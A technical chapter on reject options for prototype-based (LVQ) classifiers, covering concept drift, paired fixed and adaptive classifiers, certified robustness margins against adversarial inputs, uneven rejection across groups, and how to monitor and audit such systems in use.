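A threshold that works well in a trial, as in the prosthesis experiments, is known to suit only that trial's inputs. After deployment, an electrode may slip, a lens may age or a hospital may buy a new instrument. Researchers call such changes concept drift. *Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection* (Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. In virtual drift, only the inputs change, for example with the seasons. In real drift, the same input comes to belong to a different class, for example because people revise the class's definition.

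### When the inputs drift

Suppose each class in the example with prototypes at 0 and 12 has a standard deviation of 1. With a RelSim threshold of 0.6, the classifier accepts inputs from −12 to 4 as A and from 8 to 24 as B. A worn sensor then adds a constant offset to every reading. The table shows how the offset affects inputs from class A.

| Offset | Accepted as A | Rejected | Accepted as B |
|---|---|---|---|
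| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 6 | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 9 | 0% | 16% | 84% |

The rejection rate is 16% both at an offset of 3, where every accepted label for this class is right, and at an offset of 9, where every one is wrong. Someone who monitors only the rejection rate could mistake the fall from 95% to 16% for a recovery.

Limiting d+ so that each prototype accepts only inputs within 2.6 units reduces the share wrongly accepted at an offset of 9 from 84% to 34%. At an offset of 12, however, A's inputs lie exactly where B's used to be, so no certainty score can distinguish the two.

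Real drift, a change in the correct labels for the same inputs, can occur without changing the certainty scores. A certainty score depends only on the input and the model, so if the inputs stay the same, the scores and the rejection rate do too. Detecting the resulting errors requires newly labelled data.

Continually adjusting the threshold to keep the rejection rate at, say, 10% is a poor remedy. At an offset of 6, A's inputs are centred on the border, so the classifier would accept most of them and misclassify about half of those it accepted. The operator would also lose the warning that a rise in rejections would have given.

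### Does a fixed threshold help?

Göpfert and colleagues added a reject option to classifiers that keep learning, and tested them on twelve data streams with different kinds of drift. For four of these classifiers, three versions of nearest neighbours and an adaptive random forest, rejecting 10% of inputs raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, and rejecting 20% raised it by 5.6. If accuracy had been 85% without rejection, the first figure would mean that about 44 of every 100 rejected inputs would have been misclassified. Fischer and Wollstadt cite this study for their statement that a reject option with a fixed threshold does not significantly improve performance under drift, but its results are more favourable than that.

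Göpfert and colleagues also tested a fifth classifier, a perceptron, which separates two classes by a straight line. The data formed two rectangular clusters that move towards each other, overlap and separate again on opposite sides. The perceptron was surprisingly accurate, but rejection hardly raised its accuracy on the inputs it accepted. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used only recent inputs rejected more as the clusters overlapped, and its accuracy on accepted inputs rose.

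On photographs of outdoor objects, accuracy fell sharply for about 500 inputs. Rejections peaked at the same time, and when the classifier accepted 80% of inputs overall, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. A fixed threshold can therefore reduce the effect of a temporary disturbance on accuracy, but the classifier withholds a run of decisions.

A designer should expect worse results than these, for two reasons. Göpfert and colleagues chose the thresholds to accept a certain share of the whole stream, which nobody can see in advance. The classifiers also received the true label after every decision and learned from it. None of them was an LVQ model, so the results don't show how well a fixed RelSim threshold handles drift.

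An earlier method, the Droplets algorithm, makes rejection part of the learning and treats some regions of the input space as a "reject" class. Loeffel (2017), who helped to develop it, argues that a classifier should be able to disconnect itself when drift leaves it without the information it needs to label accurately. Göpfert and colleagues object that the user can't adjust the algorithm's rejections to match a required level of certainty.

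In *Prototype-Based Classifiers in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Biehl, Abadi and colleagues (2020) modelled a stream in which the class proportions change over time. Basic LVQ training coped with this drift, and adding weight decay, which is meant to make the model forget old inputs, did not improve the results.

### A fixed classifier paired with one that learns

A classifier that adapts to new inputs may become less accurate on old ones. Fischer addresses this with two LVQ classifiers. The first is trained before delivery and never changes. The second starts empty and learns during operation, adding prototypes where errors accumulate and deleting ones that are no longer useful. For each input, both classifiers compute a label and its RelSim, and the system outputs the label with the higher RelSim.

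The second classifier learns from a labelled input if

- it is more certain than the fixed classifier,
- the fixed classifier is more certain but wrong, or
- both have a RelSim below 0.6.

Fischer tested the pair on data split into two parts, one available before delivery and one that appeared only during use. For the handwritten digits and the outdoor objects, the second part consisted of new classes. The table compares the pair with a single LVQ classifier that kept adapting.

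| Data | Known part: pair / single | New part: pair / single |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 95.0% / 90.7% | 89.0% / 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.6% / 86.7% | 91.7% / 94.3% |
| Outdoor objects | 65.1% / 44.8% | 38.9% / 58.2% |

The pair preserves accuracy on what the system had learned by delivery but lowers accuracy on new inputs. On the outdoor objects, the gain and the loss are each about 20 points, and overall accuracy is almost the same. The pair is the better choice for a safety function that must keep working on a defined set of situations, but the worse choice for a robot that mostly meets new objects.

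The weak point is the comparison of two RelSim values from different distance measures. Fischer calls the resulting failure confidence drift. In one experiment with two-class chequerboard data, the known part needed only one of the two measurements, so the fixed GMLVQ model learned to ignore the other. Both measurements mattered in the new part, but the fixed classifier still had high certainty there and overruled the adapting one. Accuracy on the new data was 49.35%, no better than guessing.

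Fischer's correction leaves the fixed classifier's labels alone and changes only the distance used for its certainty:

Λ = α · Λ_corrected + (1 − α) · Λ_original

The program updates the corrected matrix when the fixed classifier is more certain but wrong. It also learns α, the weight given to the correction. On the chequerboard, accuracy on new data rose to 90.28%, while accuracy on known data fell from 94.94% to 92.06%. On the handwritten digits, the same correction raised accuracy on new classes from 59.5% to 84.7%. But in the first experiment, using LGMLVQ instead of GMLVQ gave 91.7% accuracy on new digits without any correction, so the choice of model may matter as much as the correction.

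This system always outputs a label. A designer could make it reject inputs when both RelSim values are low, but Fischer did not test that here. Rejection would also complicate learning. If only rejected inputs go to a person for a true label, the system gets no feedback on the inputs it accepted, including the confident errors that the correction needs. Someone would also have to label a sample of the accepted inputs.

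### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone who wants a wrong decision can alter an input slightly so that it crosses a border. Prototype classifiers offer a guarantee against small alterations, which follows in two steps. Let D+ and D− be the plain, unsquared distances to the winning prototype and to the nearest prototype of another class. A change of size s can increase the distance to the winner by at most s, and it can reduce the distance to any other prototype by at most s. The label therefore stays the same as long as D+ + s < D− − s, or

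s < (D− − D+) / 2

In the two-prototype example, this margin is (9 − 3)/2 = 3 for the input at 3, which is exactly the distance to the border at 6. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann prove in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* that the margin is a tight lower bound on the size of any alteration that changes the label.

The margin can be much too cautious for a particular input. For an input at −36, the margin is (48 − 36)/2 = 6, although the border is 42 away. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a better bound for Euclidean distance, which is the smallest of the input's distances to the borders between the winner and each prototype of another class.

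The score Dist uses only the nearest of those prototypes, so with several prototypes it doesn't guarantee that every border is at least that far away. Suppose class B has a second prototype at −5. For the input at 3, this is now the nearest B prototype, and Dist is 5.5. But the border with the prototype at 12 is still only 3 away.

A reject option makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong decision but easier to cause a missed one. With a threshold of 2 on either the margin or Dist, the classifier rejects everything between 4 and 8. To get the input at 3 accepted as B, an attacker has to move it by 5 instead of 3, but a move of slightly more than 1 is enough to get it rejected. In general, with a margin m and a threshold θ, forcing a wrong accepted label takes a change of at least m + θ, while forcing a rejection may take little more than m − θ. Where the fallback is hard braking, an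 attacker may only want to cause a rejection.

### How robust LVQ models were in tests

In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) tested several classifiers of handwritten digits against nine adversarial attacks. One of the models, GTLVQ, uses flat surfaces instead of points as prototypes. The table shows accuracy under the worst attack for each kind of alteration. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

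| Model (prototypes per class) | Unaltered | Total change up to 1.5 | Up to 0.3 on every pixel | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Network trained on altered images | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ (128) | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| GMLVQ (49) | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| GTLVQ (10) | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |

GLVQ and GTLVQ did well without special training, except when every pixel could change. GMLVQ did worst, which matters because it is otherwise the natural choice to use with RelSim. Its training produces a large margin in the stretched space, where the guarantee applies, but that margin may be tiny in the original measurements.

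If the learned distance stretches some direction by a factor of 10, a change of 0.3 along it counts as 3, so a margin of 3 protects only against changes below 0.3. The designer can calculate how much protection remains by dividing the margin by the largest stretch, which for GMLVQ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Λ.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the same relation for features from a deep network. If the network never stretches distances from an input by more than a factor L, a margin of ε among the features guarantees that the label stays the same when the input changes by up to ε/L. An ordinary network has no useful limit of this kind. Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network when the features move too far. A smaller L does not automatically help, because it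 also brings the prototypes closer together and shrinks the margin.

On handwritten digits, Khan and colleagues' combination of this training with GLVQ was still about 52.9% accurate when every pixel could change by up to 0.2, while the networks without it failed almost completely. They call the result empirical because they enforce the limit only on sampled noise. A random change to 784 pixels rarely points in the direction to which the network is most sensitive, which is the direction an attacker would search for.

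Saralajew and colleagues did not test a reject option, and both they and Khan and colleagues compare models by accuracy under attack. A rejection threshold might look very effective if it is tested only with attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a wrong label. These attacks stop just past the decision border, where any margin threshold rejects the input. A fair test has to search for changes that make the classifier give a wrong label without rejecting the input, and count separately the attacks that only force a rejection.

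Many of the altered digits that fooled GLVQ and GTLVQ looked like a mixture of two digits. This is encouraging for human review, because a person might well find such an image ambiguous too. The changes that fooled the other models were often harder to make sense of.

None of this shows that an input resembles the training data. The margin is 6 both at A's prototype and at −36, where class A has no data. A large margin means only that a small change to the input won't alter the label, even if the label is wrong. The limit on d+ is therefore still necessary.

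### Rejections that fall unevenly

A threshold can improve the average and still leave one group worse off relative to the rest. For example, a clinic's classifier might examine 900 patients from group 1 and 100 from group 2, with scores that rank errors well only in group 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without rejection | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |
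| Rejected | 60, of which 36 errors | 30, of which 3 errors | 90, of which 39 errors |
| Errors among accepted | 9 of 840 (1.1%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 16 of 910 (1.8%) |

The overall error rate falls by two thirds, but the rate in group 2 doesn't fall at all, and nearly a third of that group's patients wait for a second test. The gap in error rates between the groups grows from 5 to 9 percentage points.

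A prototype model can produce this pattern when its prototypes mainly represent the larger group. If group 2's measurements come from an instrument that reads higher, the offsets in the drift table apply to that group permanently. A small offset causes unnecessary rejections, and a large one causes confident errors. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because it would reject even more of the correct labels before it rejected the errors. Giving the group its own prototypes or correcting the instrument addresses the cause.

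In the prosthesis research, amputees did best with a lower threshold than able-bodied people when the classifier was LDA, so a designer who had tested only able-bodied people would have chosen a threshold that was too strict for the intended users. Designers should report the rejection rate and the errors among accepted inputs for each group, and test enough cases in each group to estimate both.

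### The people who receive the rejections

Göpfert and colleagues cite research on robots in which failures measurably affected users' trust, and they expect rejection to help by preventing visible errors. They also expect that how a system explains a rejection and the certainty of a label will matter. They did not test either point with users. A system with few errors can still be unpleasant to use, as with the prosthesis cursor that participants found sluggish at a threshold of 0.80.

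When a person decides the rejected cases, the benefit of rejection depends on how carefully they review them. Suppose the classifier rejects 1,000 cases and 300 of the withheld labels are wrong. A reviewer who examines every case and errs in 5% of them makes 50 errors. If the screen shows the withheld label and the reviewer accepts it without examining the case half of the time, the total is 175 errors. If the reviewer always accepts it, all 300 errors remain, and the clinic has still paid for the reviews.

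Drift makes careful review harder when it matters most. In the earlier hospital example, a rejection rate of 10% meant about four reviews per working day. If drift raises the rate to 30%, a physician with one hour for reviews has twelve cases and 5 minutes for each, instead of 15. A hospital should decide in advance what to do if daily reviews exceed a certain number, such as suspending the classifier. Otherwise, staff may rush the reviews or lower the threshold to clear the queue.

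A hospital can test how much reviewers rely on the classifier's withheld label by hiding it from them in a random half of the cases. If reviewers agree with the label much more often when they can see it, they are relying on it too much. The hospital can also measure their error rate directly by including some cases with known answers.

### What to monitor

The rejection rate is the easiest quantity to monitor because it needs no labels. It is most informative when measured separately for each prototype, along with the number of inputs to which that prototype is nearest. At an offset of 12 in the drift example, A's prototype is nearest to almost no inputs, and a limit on d+ for B's prototype would reject all of B's inputs. If the rejection rate is averaged over both classes, this looks like an ordinary rise in rejections.

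Rejection counts vary partly by chance. If a prototype is the closest match for 500 independent inputs a week and the classifier normally rejects 10% of them, the weekly rejection count averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count above 70 or below 30 deserves attention. Consecutive camera images are not independent, so their rejection counts vary much more.

The split between borderline and unfamiliar rejections helps to narrow down the cause, as does the average displacement, which is the average difference between each input and its nearest prototype. If the inputs of both classes have shifted by 3 in the same direction, that suggests a sensor offset rather than a change in one class.

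| Observation | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Same displacement at every prototype | Shift in a sensor | Recalibrate the sensor |
| More unfamiliar rejections at one prototype | New class or new variety of a known one | Label a sample and consider a new prototype |
| More borderline rejections between two classes | Classes overlap more than before | Add a measurement or reset the thresholds |
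| Steady rejections, more errors among accepted inputs | Changed labels or confident errors | Retrain, and suspend automatic decisions if the errors are serious |

The failure in the last row is the most dangerous, and only an audit can detect it. The auditor has to determine the true labels of a random sample of accepted inputs, including those with high certainty. Suppose the error rate among accepted inputs is normally 1% and an unknown class raises it to 3.5%. In an audit of 300 inputs, the expected number of errors rises from 3 to 10.5. An alarm set at 8 or more errors would detect this change about 80% of the time, and would give a false alarm in about 1% of audits when the error rate is normal.

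An audit of 300 inputs may contain only a few from a rare class or a small group, so these need separate samples. The reviewers' decisions on rejected inputs also show the share of true rejects, without extra work. If that share falls while the audited error rate stays low, the threshold has become too strict for the current inputs, and the designer can lower it after a test on recent labelled data.
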